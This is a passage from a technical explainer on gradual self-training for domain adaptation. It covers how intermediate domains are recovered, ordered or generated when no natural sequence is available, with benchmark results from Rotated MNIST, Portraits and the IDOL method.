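# Constructing intermediate domains for gradual self-training when no gradual sequence is given

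## What is gradual self-training, and what does it need that is often missing?

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose working data differ from their training data. A domain here means a dataset together with the probability distribution it is drawn from. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a researcher has labelled examples from one domain, the source, and only unlabelled examples from another, the target, and wants a classifier that makes few mistakes on the target. This situation is common: sensors drift as they age, road conditions change around self-driving cars, and the neural signals that feed a brain-machine interface shift within a day. Labelling new data after each change is slow and expensive, while unlabelled data tend to accumulate anyway.

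Most domain adaptation methods go from source to target in one step, and theoretical guarantees cover them only when the shift is small, meaning roughly that it is hard to tell which of the two domains an example came from. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proposed gradual self-training for larger shifts that happen little by little. The method adapts the classifier from source to target through a series of intermediate domains, which are unlabelled datasets whose distributions lie between those of the source and target.

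### The algorithm

Ordinary self-training uses the current classifier to predict a label, called a pseudo-label, for every unlabelled example, then fits a new classifier to these pseudo-labels as if they were true. Whether this helps depends on how many of the initial pseudo-labels are correct.

Suppose the source domain has two tight clusters of points on a circle, class A due east and class B due west, and a classifier separates them along the north–south line. The target domain has the same clusters turned by 120 degrees, which puts class A in the western half and class B in the eastern half, so the source classifier gets every point wrong. Self-training on the target does not help, because a clean boundary separates the wrong pseudo-labels and the new classifier reproduces the mistake. If the clusters are turned by only 30 degrees, each stays on its own side of the line and all the pseudo-labels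 are correct. A new classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both clusters will then tilt that boundary by 30 degrees. Three more rounds, with the clusters turned another 30 degrees each time, reach 120 degrees with every label right.

In symbols, number the domains from 0 (the source) to *T* (the target), and write *S*ₜ for the unlabelled data of domain *t*. The first classifier, *h*₀, comes from ordinary training on the source labels. Then, for *t* = 1, 2, …, *T*,

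$$h_t = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{x \in S_t} \ell\big(f(x),\, h_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

Here 𝓗 is the family of classifiers, ℓ is a loss that grows as the prediction *f*(*x*) departs from the pseudo-label *h*ₜ₋₁(*x*), and "arg min" denotes the *f* with the smallest total loss. Only the source classifier is trained on true labels, and each later classifier is trained only on pseudo-labels from the one before it.

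Short steps keep the pseudo-labels accurate because of the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest data. Suppose *h*ₜ₋₁ classifies all of domain *t* − 1 correctly with margin *m*. If every point moves less than *m* on the way to domain *t*, no point crosses the boundary, and every pseudo-label in domain *t* is correct. If there is enough data and some classifier in the family can separate domain *t* with the same margin, refitting restores the margin, and the same argument applies to the next step. Real classifiers begin with some errors, though, and rounds of self-training can add to them. Kumar and colleagues show that in bad cases a single round can double the error even when the data have not shifted. More steps are therefore not always better. In *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) varied the number of steps on four datasets,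 averaging 20 runs per setting, and found that the target error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

Gradual self-training depends on two choices that look like implementation details, regularisation and hard labels. Regularisation is any device that restrains the classifier during training. The old classifier already agrees with its own pseudo-labels, so nothing in the sum above forces *f* to differ from it, and the boundary moves because regularisation requires a wide margin. Hard labels give each example a definite class instead of the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes. On rotated images of handwritten digits, Kumar and colleagues got 83.8% accuracy with both, 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with probabilities as labels. In ordinary supervised learning, the need for regularisation fades as data accumulate, but here, with ten times as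 many images (20,000 instead of 2,000), accuracy was still about 55% without it, against 87% with it.

### How long is a step?

Judging whether a step is short requires a distance between distributions. This field usually uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For example, suppose one domain has half its mass at 0 on a line and half at 10, and another has half at 1 and half at 11. Moving the mass from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11 gives an average distance of 1, while moving it from 0 to 11 and from 10 to 1 gives an average of 10. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 1.

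The general form, as He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, write it, has a power *p* in it:

$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \left(\inf_{\gamma \in \Gamma(\mu,\nu)} \int d(x,y)^p \, d\gamma(x,y)\right)^{1/p}$$

Γ(μ, ν) is the set of all ways to pair the mass of μ with the mass of ν, and *d* is the ordinary distance between two points. When *p* = 1, the formula gives the plain average from the example. Larger values of *p* give long moves more weight, and in the limit *p* = ∞ only the longest move counts.

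The choice of *p* matters because two shifts with the same average move can affect a classifier differently. Suppose all the mass starts at 0. In one shift, all of it moves to 5. In another, 95% stays at 0 and 5% moves to 100. The average move is 5 in both cases, but a classifier with its boundary at 6 still labels every point correctly after the first shift and mislabels 5% of points after the second. The margin argument above depends on the longest move, so Kumar and colleagues use *p* = ∞ in their theory.

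They also tested this by replacing the gradually rotated digits with 20 intermediate domains, each made by swapping in another 5% of digits already rotated by the full 55 to 60 degrees. On average, each step covers a twentieth of the way, but every image that changes jumps straight to the full rotation. The classifier ended at 33.5% on the target, against 33.0% for self-training on the target directly. Gradually mixing in target data is therefore no substitute for data that lie between the source and the target. The total length of the path also matters, because the error bound of Wang and colleagues grows with the summed length of all the steps, so a detour raises the bound even if each step is short.

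### Four benchmarks, several set-ups

Nearly all the evidence in this field comes from four datasets.

Rotated MNIST consists of rotated images from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and the task is to name the digit. Color-Shift MNIST, which Wang and colleagues built for their experiments, adds a constant to every pixel of the MNIST images, so that values between 0 and 1 end up between 1 and 2. Portraits consists of photographs of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to classify gender while fashions, hairstyles and facial expressions change over the decades. Cover Type is a table in which each row describes a place by 54 features. The task is to predict what kind of forest grows there, and the rows are ordered from nearest to water to farthest from it.

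The domains in each of the four datasets have a known order, given by angle, size of the pixel shift, year, or distance to water. Papers about missing intermediate domains therefore simulate the problem by hiding the order or discarding domains. This makes it possible to measure how well a method compensates for the missing information, but the results are weaker evidence about problems where nobody knows what the intermediate domains should be.

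The set-ups differ from paper to paper, more than the shared names suggest.

| Benchmark | Kumar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, source → target | 0–5° → 55–60° | 0° → 60° | 0° → 45° |
| Color-Shift MNIST, source → target | not used | pixels +0 → +1, different images at each end | pixels +0 → +1, the same 50,000 images at both ends |
| Portraits, source → target | 1905–1935 → 1969–1973 | 1905–1930 → 2010–2013 | split modelled on Kumar and colleagues |
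| Cover Type, source → target | nearest 50,000 rows → farthest 50,000 | same | same |

Accuracies on Rotated MNIST can be compared within a paper but not across papers, because the set-ups differ. Self-training directly on the target, with no intermediate domains, gives 33.0% in the set-up of Kumar and colleagues and 50.3% in that of He and colleagues. The method and the digits are the same, but He and colleagues use a different network and a target 10 to 15 degrees closer to the source. They also use the same 50,000 images for the source and the target, so every source digit has a rotated copy in the target, whereas each image appears at only one angle in the set-up of Kumar and colleagues.

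### What a known order is worth

*Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains* (Chen and Chao, 2021) uses the Rotated MNIST set-up in which the target images are rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. It lists an accuracy of 33.0% for self-training directly on the target and 87.9% for gradual self-training along the known order of angles. Both figures match those of Kumar and colleagues, including the error margins, so they almost certainly come from the same experiment rather than a replication.

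Extra data alone do not explain the gain. When Kumar and colleagues self-trained on all the same intermediate and target images pooled together, without the sequence, accuracy reached only 38.0%.

Gradual self-training also helps most on Rotated MNIST, where Kumar and colleagues find that it closes nearly all of the gap between the source classifier and the oracle classifier used as an upper bound. On the two real datasets, Portraits and Cover Type, it closes about half of that gap. On Portraits, direct self-training reaches 76.9% and gradual self-training reaches 83.8%. On Cover Type, the source classifier scores 62.8%, direct self-training adds 0.7 points, and gradual self-training adds 7.6, with a margin of error of 3.7.

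### Three ways for the sequence to be missing

All of these gains require natural domains, meaning intermediate data that was collected from the world or supplied with the benchmark and is already in sequence. Researchers often lack such domains, and the possible remedies depend on what is missing.

**The intermediate examples may exist without an order.** Their time stamps may never have been recorded, or privacy rules may make them unavailable. Chen and Chao measured the effect of losing the order by splitting the intermediate data into random groups and running gradual self-training along them. Accuracy on Rotated MNIST fell from 87.9% to 39.5%, little better than with no sequence at all. On Portraits it fell only from 83.8% to 81.1%, so the effect varies greatly with the data. The remedy is to work out where each example belongs in the sequence. This produces recovered domains, which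 consist of real data in a reconstructed order.

**Too few natural domains.** In this case, the order of the domains is known but the gaps between them are wide. He et al. ran plain gradual self-training on their version of Rotated MNIST with different numbers of evenly spaced intermediate domains. Accuracy was 50.3% with none, and 56.3%, 61.6%, 66.3% and 75.5% with one, two, three and four, with no sign of leveling off.

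Scarcity can also mean too little data in the sequence as a whole. In Chen and Chao's experiments, keeping only 30% of the intermediate images, in the correct order, lowered accuracy by 14% on Rotated MNIST and 5% on Portraits. Merging the domains into groups twice the size lowered accuracy by 11% on Rotated MNIST, even though no images were removed. The loss from merging is easy to repair if someone can sort the examples within each group more finely. Sorting can't recover missing images, so the usual response is to compute new points from the domains on either side of the gap.

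In the standard unsupervised domain adaptation problem, there is a labelled source dataset, an unlabelled target dataset and no data in between. He and colleagues' baseline results without intermediate domains are 50.3% on Rotated MNIST, 40.5% on Color-Shift MNIST, 73.3% on Portraits and 63.0% on Cover Type. Any intermediate domains must be generated by computing new points from the source and target data. Unsorted intermediate data still contains the real path from source to target, and a sparse sequence still fixes a few points along it. With only the source and target, a method has to construct the path itself, and its assumptions about that path directly affect the pseudo-labels.

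## Can source and target data alone show which path joins them?

Source and target data alone cannot, in general, show which path joins them. Two different paths can lead from the same source data to the same unlabelled target data, with every target point getting opposite labels under the two paths. A method given only the source and target data has to assume one of the paths, and more data of the same kind will not correct a wrong assumption.

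### Two rotations, one target

In this made-up example, each turning cluster from the previous section is shrunk to a single point on a circle of radius 1. In the source, class A sits at 0 degrees and class B at 180 degrees, with half of the data at each. The target is the source turned by 120 degrees, so class A ends at 120 degrees and class B at 300 degrees.

If class A starts at 0 degrees and class B at 180, turning the source by 120 degrees gives an unlabelled target with half the data at 120 degrees and half at 300. Turning the source by 60 degrees in the opposite direction gives the same unlabelled target, because class A moves to −60 degrees, which is the same as 300, and class B moves to 120. Every label is reversed between the two cases, so any classifier's accuracies on the two targets add up to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect on one gets every point wrong on the other.

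Natural data from between the source and target show which path joins them. A turn of 120 degrees carries the points through the arcs from 0 to 120 and from 180 to 300, while a turn of −60 degrees carries them through the other two arcs. Unlabelled data at rotations of 30, 60 and 90 degrees lie on the arcs of the longer turn, which rules out the shorter one. Gradual self-training can then proceed in 30-degree steps, as in the previous section. In this noiseless case, a single natural domain at 60 degrees would be enough. We still have to assume that the data moved gradually rather than in a jump, but this is a much weaker assumption than knowing which way they turned.

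### What the cheapest pairing does

Many methods build a path by pairing source points with target points, then moving each source point towards its partner. A common choice is the pairing with the smallest total squared distance, which optimal transport finds.

On a circle of radius 1, two points separated by an angle θ are at squared distance 2 − 2cos θ. After a turn of *a* degrees, each source point is *a* degrees from its own class in the target and 180 − *a* degrees from the other class. The costs per point are therefore

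$$c_{\text{own}} = 2 - 2\cos a, \qquad c_{\text{other}} = 2 - 2\cos(180^\circ - a) = 2 + 2\cos a$$

The costs are equal when cos *a* = 0, at 90 degrees. Beyond that angle, the lowest-cost pairing matches every point to the wrong class.

| Turn *a* | Squared cost, own class | Squared cost, other class | Distance of own-class midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.27 | 3.73 | 0.97 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
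| 90° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 150° | 3.73 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The optimisation is correct, but choosing the least total movement means assuming that the world changed as little as the two datasets allow. In this example, it changed more.

The example is unusually symmetrical. If class A made up 70% of the data, 70% of the unlabelled target points would be at 120 degrees, and anyone who assumed that class proportions stay fixed could match the classes correctly. The pairing that moves the points least overall would still be wrong. It would send 30% of the data from class A to class B's position and all of class B, another 30%, to class A's position, so 60% of the data would switch class.

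The last column of the table concerns a separate problem, which arises even when the pairing is correct. The straight line between a point and its rotated copy passes inside the circle, and its midpoint lies at distance cos(*a*/2) from the centre. At 120 degrees the midpoints are halfway to the centre, and at 180 degrees the midpoints of both classes would be at the centre. For two points and a boundary through the centre, this shrinkage does little harm, since the midpoints still lie in the right direction. Averaging does more harm with images, because the average of an upright digit and a rotated copy is two faint digits on top of each other, which looks nothing like a digit turned halfway. In samples shown by He and colleagues, points interpolated between raw images did not resemble rotating digits, while points interpolated in the compressed code of an autoencoder (a network trained to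 shrink images and rebuild them) did.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

The circle is a simple case of a known result. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) defines a learner as any function that takes a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample and returns a classifier. This includes a method that generates twenty intermediate datasets and then self-trains along them, because it generates them all from those two samples.

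They then ask which assumptions guarantee success, meaning that one learner, with a fixed and finite amount of data, comes close to the best available classifier on every problem that satisfies the assumptions. Three candidates were popular:

- The unlabelled source and target distributions are similar, in the sense that the classifiers under consideration cannot easily separate them.
- Some single classifier in the family has low error on both domains.
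- The same input has the same label probabilities in both domains. The field calls this covariate shift.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with either of the other two assumptions is not enough, whatever the algorithm.

The circle satisfies covariate shift and has a good joint classifier, but the source and target distributions are far apart. After the 120-degree turn, a straight boundary from 150 to 330 degrees labels both source and target perfectly. After the −60-degree turn, a straight boundary from 60 to 240 degrees also labels both perfectly. Both histories are internally consistent, and a learner has no grounds for preferring either.

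Their own example fails in the other way. On a line of evenly spaced points, the source occupies the odd positions, all labeled 0, and the target occupies the even positions, all labeled 1. No input occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds trivially. When the spacing is fine, a single-threshold classifier can hardly tell the domains apart, yet the best threshold for the source is wrong on nearly the whole target. Small steps alone therefore do not protect a method, because its success depends on whether labels vary smoothly with position.

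Ben-David and colleagues also examine a common fix, giving more weight to source examples that resemble target data. They construct pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where this reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other. In the circle example, the choice of rotation direction plays the same role as the reweighting.

The standard error bound gives another view of the gap. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets it out, leaving aside a term for finite samples, every classifier *h* satisfies

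$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here *R*ₛ and *R*ₜ are the error rates on source and target, *d* measures how well the classifier family can separate the two unlabelled datasets, and λ is the combined error of the best joint classifier. On the circle, the source classifier's source error and λ are both zero, but *d* is 2, its maximum, so the bound shows only that the target error is at most 100%. In ordinary problems nobody can compute λ, because it depends on the target labels.

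These are worst-case results, and they don't predict failure on any particular dataset. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings where unlabelled target data provably help, and where a large unlabelled sample lets the labelled source sample stay at its ordinary size. They also find that, even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes testable learning, in which the algorithm may reject a target sample instead of returning a classifier for it. Rejection makes sense for the circle, where the data don't justify any classifier.

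### The assumption of invariant labels

The bound for gradual self-training is smaller for shorter paths, but this doesn't favour the wrong rotation, because Wang and colleagues measure path length between joint distributions of inputs and labels. Suppose class A has the label +1 and class B the label −1, and distance counts both position and label. Moving a point by 120 degrees to its own class is a distance of √3, about 1.73. Moving it by 60 degrees to the other class is a distance of 1 in position and 2 in label, which combine to √5, about 2.24. The correct rotation is therefore the shorter path when labels are included, but if only position is counted, the wrong rotation is shorter, at 1 against 1.73.

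Nobody can compute the labelled distance in practice because the target labels are missing. He and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that, in some feature space (the representation a network computes from the raw input), the probability of each label given the features is the same in every domain. This is covariate shift again, applied to features instead of raw inputs. They conclude that under this assumption the labelled distance reduces to the unlabelled one, which an algorithm can estimate.

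That conclusion fails on the circle. A single fixed rule, the boundary from 150 to 330 degrees, labels every domain from 0 to 120 degrees correctly, so the assumption holds in the raw coordinates. But the unlabelled distance is still 1, while the labelled distance is 1.73. The two distances agree only if the pairing with the smallest distance also matches each class to itself, and invariant labels do not ensure that. So a method needs a space in which classes stay closer to themselves than to each other throughout the shift, which is a considerably stronger requirement than invariant labels.

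Such a space may exist, but source and target data alone don't identify it. Describing each point on the circle by its angle turns rotation into movement along a line. Midpoints then no longer shrink, since halfway from 0 to 120 is 60. But a line of angles has to start somewhere. If it runs from −30 to 330 degrees, the target points sit at 120 and 300, and the pairing with the least total movement shifts both classes by +120, which is correct. If it runs from −120 to 240, the same target points sit at −60 and 120, and the pairing with the least total movement shifts both classes by −60. The two descriptions fit the data equally well, so the choice of where to cut the circle determines the path.

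### Where the missing information can come from

Real intermediate data give the most direct evidence of which path joins source and target. In experiments by He and colleagues on Rotated MNIST with no real intermediate domains, adding one to four generated domains gave accuracies of 47.2% to 48.5%, slightly below the 50.3% from self-training directly on the target. With two real intermediate domains, adding four generated domains in each gap raised accuracy from 61.6% to 70.3%. He and colleagues suggest that a path generated from only the two ends misses the curve of the rotation, and that a real intermediate domain pulls it closer to the true route.

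A feature space that suits the shift can also identify the path, and sometimes the raw inputs already suit it. In Color-Shift MNIST, for example, the shift moves every image by the same amount. Pairing each image with its own shifted copy then always gives the smallest total squared distance, because the shift adds the same amount to that total for every one-to-one pairing. The straight line from each image to its copy is therefore exactly the real path. Four generated domains raised accuracy from 40.5% to 79.1% without any natural intermediate data. Accuracy improved because the method's assumption matches how the benchmark's designers made the shift, so this result is weak evidence about shifts of unknown shape.

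The third possibility is a physical model of what lies between source and target. Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026) use one in *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* for structural health monitoring, where a classifier judges from vibration data whether a structure is damaged. Labelled damage data are scarce, and a classifier trained on one structure often fails on another, so they simulate intermediate structures by gradually changing the design.

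Dardeno and colleagues' first case used only simulated bridges. The source had one support at mid-span, and the target had a second support three-quarters of the way along. Varying a single parameter moved the second support into place while increasing its stiffness and mass from zero, which produced 16 intermediate bridges. Some of these could not stand in reality, but the model can still compute how they would vibrate. The task was to tell healthy from damaged decks using the first 15 natural frequencies with added noise. They compared a linear classifier with a geodesic flow kernel, a similarity measure that itself interpolates between the main directions of variation in two neighbouring domains.

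| Intermediate bridges | Linear classifier | Geodesic flow kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 46.8% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 74.0% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The rows with one to four intermediates are optimistic because, for each number, Dardeno and colleagues drew 60 random chains and used the target labels to select the best. They present this as an upper bound, not a usable procedure. The row for the chain of all 16 is the one to trust because it needed no such selection.

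The second case used real structures at both ends. The source was a small aluminium "bridge", a one-metre deck on three columns, and the target was an "aeroplane" made by attaching a fuselage to the deck and moving the middle column. The classes were an undamaged structure, a slot cut through the deck, and a notch in one column. Between the source and target, Dardeno and colleagues used 500 finite-element models (simulations that divide a structure into many small pieces), lengthening the fuselage and shifting the column step by step. They ran the whole procedure separately for each of seven sensors.

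Direct transfer from bridge to aeroplane gave between 61% and 67% accuracy with the kernel classifier, and at several sensors the accuracy was exactly that of a classifier that treats the two kinds of damage as one. When transfer passed through all 500 models, the kernel classifier reached 100% at every sensor, and the linear classifier reached 100% at all but one, where it scored 91.7%.

Results with shorter chains depended heavily on where the models were placed. Four well-spaced models gave 100% with the kernel at six sensors. Adding a fifth, from a stretch where small changes of shape abruptly alter the vibrations, reduced the results at those sensors to between 36% and 52%. Although the extra model was a sensible halfway point in the design, it was a bad one in the vibration data, which self-training uses. Dardeno and colleagues found this stretch by comparing the main direction of variation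 in neighbouring domains, a check that needs no damage labels.

The study is encouraging, although its setting is easier than the circle. Some healthy measurements from the target were labelled, which rules out a complete reversal of healthy and damaged. The designers also chose where to put the damage in each simulated structure, so the labels kept their meaning by construction. One sensor had to be left out because the simulated slotted deck did not match the real one there. Anyone who can simulate the aeroplane with known damage could also train on that simulation directly and skip the bridge. A chain of intermediates would have to beat this simpler alternative.

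## How can unsorted data be put in order from source to target?

One way to sort intermediate data is to train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, and to use its output on each intermediate example as a rough position between the two. Chen and Chao's method, IDOL ("intermediate domain labeler"), builds on this idea to sort a pool of unlabelled intermediate data and divide it into a sequence of equally large domains. On Rotated MNIST, gradual self-training along these domains reached 87.5% accuracy on the target, almost as high as with the known order of angles.

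### What a good order has to achieve

It would be simpler to skip the sorting and self-train on the whole pool, then on the target. Chen and Chao explain why this works badly with the error bound of Kumar and colleagues, in which each round of self-training can multiply the error by up to

$$\beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

Here ρ is the longest move that any example has to make between neighbouring domains, and 1/*R* acts as the margin. The factor is 2 when there is no shift and 4 when the longest move is half the margin, and it grows without limit as the move approaches the margin. If a pool of digits rotated by 5 to 55 degrees is treated as one domain, ρ is nearly as large as for a direct jump to the target. Dividing the pool into narrow ranges of angle makes ρ small.

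Ideally, we would pick the sequence of intermediate domains that produces the best target classifier. We can't measure that without target labels, and there are far too many sequences to try. Even 12 examples can form three ordered groups of four in 34,650 ways, and each would need its own run of gradual self-training. IDOL therefore approximates the best sequence in two stages. The coarse stage gives every example a score for its position, and the fine stage adjusts the resulting order by checking what the classifier retains as it moves from one domain to the next.

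### Scoring one example at a time

Chen and Chao compared four scores, all arranged so that a higher score means closer to the source.

**Classifier confidence** is the probability that the current classifier assigns to its preferred class. The examples in the pool with the highest confidence under the source classifier become the first intermediate domain. After self-training on them, the adapted classifier picks the next domain from the remaining examples, and so on. *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) also ranks examples by confidence and trains on the top share. This selection doesn't use the target. Chen and Chao also found that confidence tends to select examples that are easy to classify, which aren't necessarily the closest to the source. For instance, a handwritten 0 looks much the same rotated by 40 degrees as by 10.

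**Manifold distance** uses both ends. The source network turns every image into features, and UMAP, an algorithm that lays out high-dimensional points in a few dimensions while keeping neighbours together, compresses them. If γ(*x*) is the compressed version of example *x*, the score is the distance to the nearest target point divided by the distance to the nearest source point:

$$q(x) = \frac{\min_{z \in S_T} \lVert \gamma(x) - \gamma(z) \rVert}{\min_{z \in S_0} \lVert \gamma(x) - \gamma(z) \rVert}$$

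**A domain discriminator** is a neural network with a yes-or-no output, trained to return 1 for source examples and 0 for target examples. If *g*(*x*) is its raw output and σ squashes that output into a probability, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|S_0|}\sum_{x \in S_0} \log \sigma(g(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S_T|}\sum_{x \in S_T} \log\big(1-\sigma(g(x))\big)$$

The score of a pool example is *g*(*x*). Scoring takes about 4 seconds on Portraits with one graphics card, but the scores can be unreliable in the middle of the path. A perfectly trained discriminator would output *p*₀(*x*)/(*p*₀(*x*) + *p*ₜ(*x*)), where *p*₀ and *p*ₜ are the densities of source and target data at *x*. If the source stops at 5 degrees of rotation and the target starts at 55, both densities are close to zero for a digit turned by 30 degrees, so the ratio is nearly 0/0. Training doesn't force the network to give such a digit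 an intermediate score.

The same formula shows why the method needs stable class proportions, which Chen and Chao assume. If 4s were much more common in the target than in the source, the formula would place every 4 in the pool closer to the target, whatever its angle.

**A progressively retrained discriminator** is the fourth score, and Chen and Chao's answer to the weakness in the middle. They add pool data to the two training sets a little at a time, working inwards from both ends. For a pool of *N* examples and *K* rounds, round *k* goes as follows:

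1. Train the discriminator to separate the current source side from the current target side.
2. Use it to score every example still in the pool.
3. Rank these examples by score.
4. Move the *N*/2*K* examples with the highest scores to the source side, and record their position as (2*K* − *k*)/2*K*.
5. Move the *N*/2*K* examples with the lowest scores to the target side, and record their position as *k*/2*K*.

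With 12 photographs and three rounds, two photographs move to each side per round. After the first round, the two most source-like photographs have position 5/6 and the two most target-like have 1/6. If each side started with five photographs, the discriminator then trains again on 14 instead of 10. In the second round, the next two on each side get positions 4/6 and 2/6. The last four photographs all get 3/6. This tie hardly matters in real runs, because Chen and Chao use enough rounds to put about four batches into each final domain.

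This procedure is itself a form of gradual self-training. The discriminator trains on its own most extreme predictions, with "source side" or "target side" as the label instead of a digit. As in ordinary gradual self-training, the training data should expand in short steps because predictions are most reliable close to the data the network has already trained on.

### Adapting forward and back again

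Scoring rates each example separately, but gradual self-training needs each domain as a whole to pass on class information. A group of images at about the right angle may still do this badly, for example if it contains few 7s. The fine stage of IDOL checks how well a group passes on class information, without using any labels.

The check rests on a symmetry. If two domains are close and the classifier is good on one of them, self-training should produce a good classifier for the other. The steps between them are just as short in the opposite direction, so self-training back again should also work, and the classifier that returns should make about the same predictions as the one that left. If it does not, something was lost on the way. Chen and Chao call this property cycle-consistency, a term already in use in machine translation and image generation, where researchers translate a text or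 picture and then translate it back. (Agreement on return is not proof of correct labels, since a consistent swap of two classes would also pass.)

Applied to a complete sequence, the objective is to choose the intermediate domains *S*₁, …, *S*ₜ₋₁, up to but not including the target, that minimise the disagreement on the source between the original classifier and the one that has travelled to the target and back. Write ST(*h*, *S*) for the classifier that results from self-training *h* on *S*, and let ST(*h*, (*S*, *S*′, …)) mean self-training on each in turn. Then the problem is

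$$\min_{S_1,\ldots,S_{T-1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_0}\Big[\ell\big(h_0'(x),\, h_0(x)\big)\Big]$$

$$h_T = \mathrm{ST}\big(h_0, (S_1,\ldots,S_T)\big), \qquad h_0' = \mathrm{ST}\big(h_T, (S_{T-1},\ldots,S_0)\big)$$

with *P*₀ the source distribution. Every term can be computed from unlabelled data and the source classifier. But the search over sequences is still hopeless, so Chen and Chao find one domain at a time. Given the current classifier *h*ₜ and the current domain *S*ₜ, they look for the group of remaining pool examples, *S*ₜ₊₁, that makes a single step out and back lose the least:

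$$\min_{S_{t+1}} \; \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{x \in S_t} \ell\big(h_t'(x),\, h_t(x)\big), \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ST}(h_t, S_{t+1}), \quad h_t' = \mathrm{ST}(h_{t+1}, S_t)$$

Picking a group means deciding yes or no for every example. To make the problem suitable for gradient descent, Chen and Chao give each remaining example *i* an adjustable weight *w*ᵢ of zero or more. Let *R* now stand for the set of remaining examples, θₜ for the parameters of *h*ₜ, and η for the size of a training step. They repeat six operations:

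1. Copy the parameters of the current classifier: θ ← θₜ.
2. Adapt forward by taking a training step on the remaining pool, with pseudo-labels from *h*ₜ, counting each example according to its weight. The new parameters depend on the weights:

$$\theta(w) = \theta - \frac{\eta}{|R|}\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{i \in R} w_i\, \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, h_t(x_i)\big)$$

3. Store a frozen copy of these parameters, θ′.
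4. Adapt back by taking a training step from θ(*w*) on the current domain *S*ₜ, with pseudo-labels from the frozen copy.
5. Measure how far the result now departs from the original predictions of *h*ₜ on *S*ₜ, and shift every weight in the direction that reduces the departure.
6. Set any negative weight to zero.

When the search ends, the examples with the largest weights become the next domain. The classifier self-trains on them, and the search starts again with the examples left in the pool.

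It is worth working out which examples gain weight in operation 5. Let *v*ᵢ be the gradient of example *i*'s loss in the forward step, and *G* the gradient of the final disagreement. If we ignore the way the return step depends on where it starts, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\,(\text{disagreement})}{\partial w_i} \approx -\frac{\eta}{|R|}\; v_i \cdot G$$

The weight therefore rises when *v*ᵢ and *G* point in similar directions, meaning that training harder on example *i* would also move the classifier back towards its earlier predictions. An example loses weight if its pseudo-label conflicts with what the classifier learned on the current domain.

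Chen and Chao point out that this criterion alone may not move the sequence towards the target, because the examples that best preserve the classifier's behaviour on the current domain may not lead there. They therefore initialise the weights from the coarse order, evenly spaced from 1 for the most source-like example to 0 for the most target-like, and then adjust them with the six operations. The coarse scores thus set the direction, and cycle-consistency is used to choose between examples with similar coarse scores.

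In the implementation, each repetition takes ten training steps forward and ten back. Updating the weights requires differentiating through all of these steps, which takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. On Portraits, finding one domain took about 44 seconds, so seven rounds take around five minutes.

### How well the recovered order works

The table gives target accuracy after gradual self-training along each order, before and after refinement by cycle-consistency. Without adaptation, the source classifier scored 31.9% on Rotated MNIST and 75.3% on Portraits.

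| Order of the intermediate data | Rotated MNIST | Refined | Portraits | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known (angle or year) | 87.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Random | 39.5% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| Classifier confidence | 45.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| Manifold distance | 72.4% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| Discriminator | 82.1% | 86.2% | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| Progressive discriminator | 85.7% | 87.5% | 83.4% | 85.5% |

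On Rotated MNIST, the biggest improvement comes from using the target to order the data. Ordering by confidence, which ignores the target, beats a random order by only 6 points, whereas ordering by manifold distance beats it by 33. Retraining the discriminator in rounds adds 3.6 points over the plain discriminator, but each figure has a margin of error of 2.7 points, and the difference shrinks to 1.3 after refinement. This progressive training plausibly helps, but these runs are not enough to confirm it.

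Chen and Chao report two different Portraits figures for the unrefined progressive discriminator, 83.4% in the main results and 82.3% in the supplement. The supplement's figure is identical to the plain discriminator's, including the margin of error, so it looks like a copying slip. If 82.3% were correct, though, progressive training would have brought no improvement on Portraits.

Refinement raised accuracy in every row, but it could not make up for a random starting order. On Rotated MNIST, a refined random order still finished 30 points below a refined discriminator order. Refining the known order also raised accuracy, from 87.9% to 93.3%. Chen and Chao attribute this gain to inexact angles in Rotated MNIST. People write at a slant, so a digit rotated by 10 degrees may actually be tilted by 20, and IDOL can sort by how the digit looks.

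Tuning may also have contributed to the gains. Chen and Chao tuned the settings specific to IDOL on a validation set from the target domain but left the settings of gradual self-training unchanged. Someone with a real adaptation problem has no labelled target images for tuning. The comparison between refined and unrefined orders therefore probably favours refinement somewhat, though tuning alone is unlikely to explain gains of 10 or 17 points.

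### Why Portraits separates the methods so little

On Portraits, the unrefined orders all give accuracies between 79.3% and 83.8%, and several of the differences between them are no larger than the margins of error, which range from 0.8 to 1.8 points. A random order gives higher accuracy than ordering by confidence.

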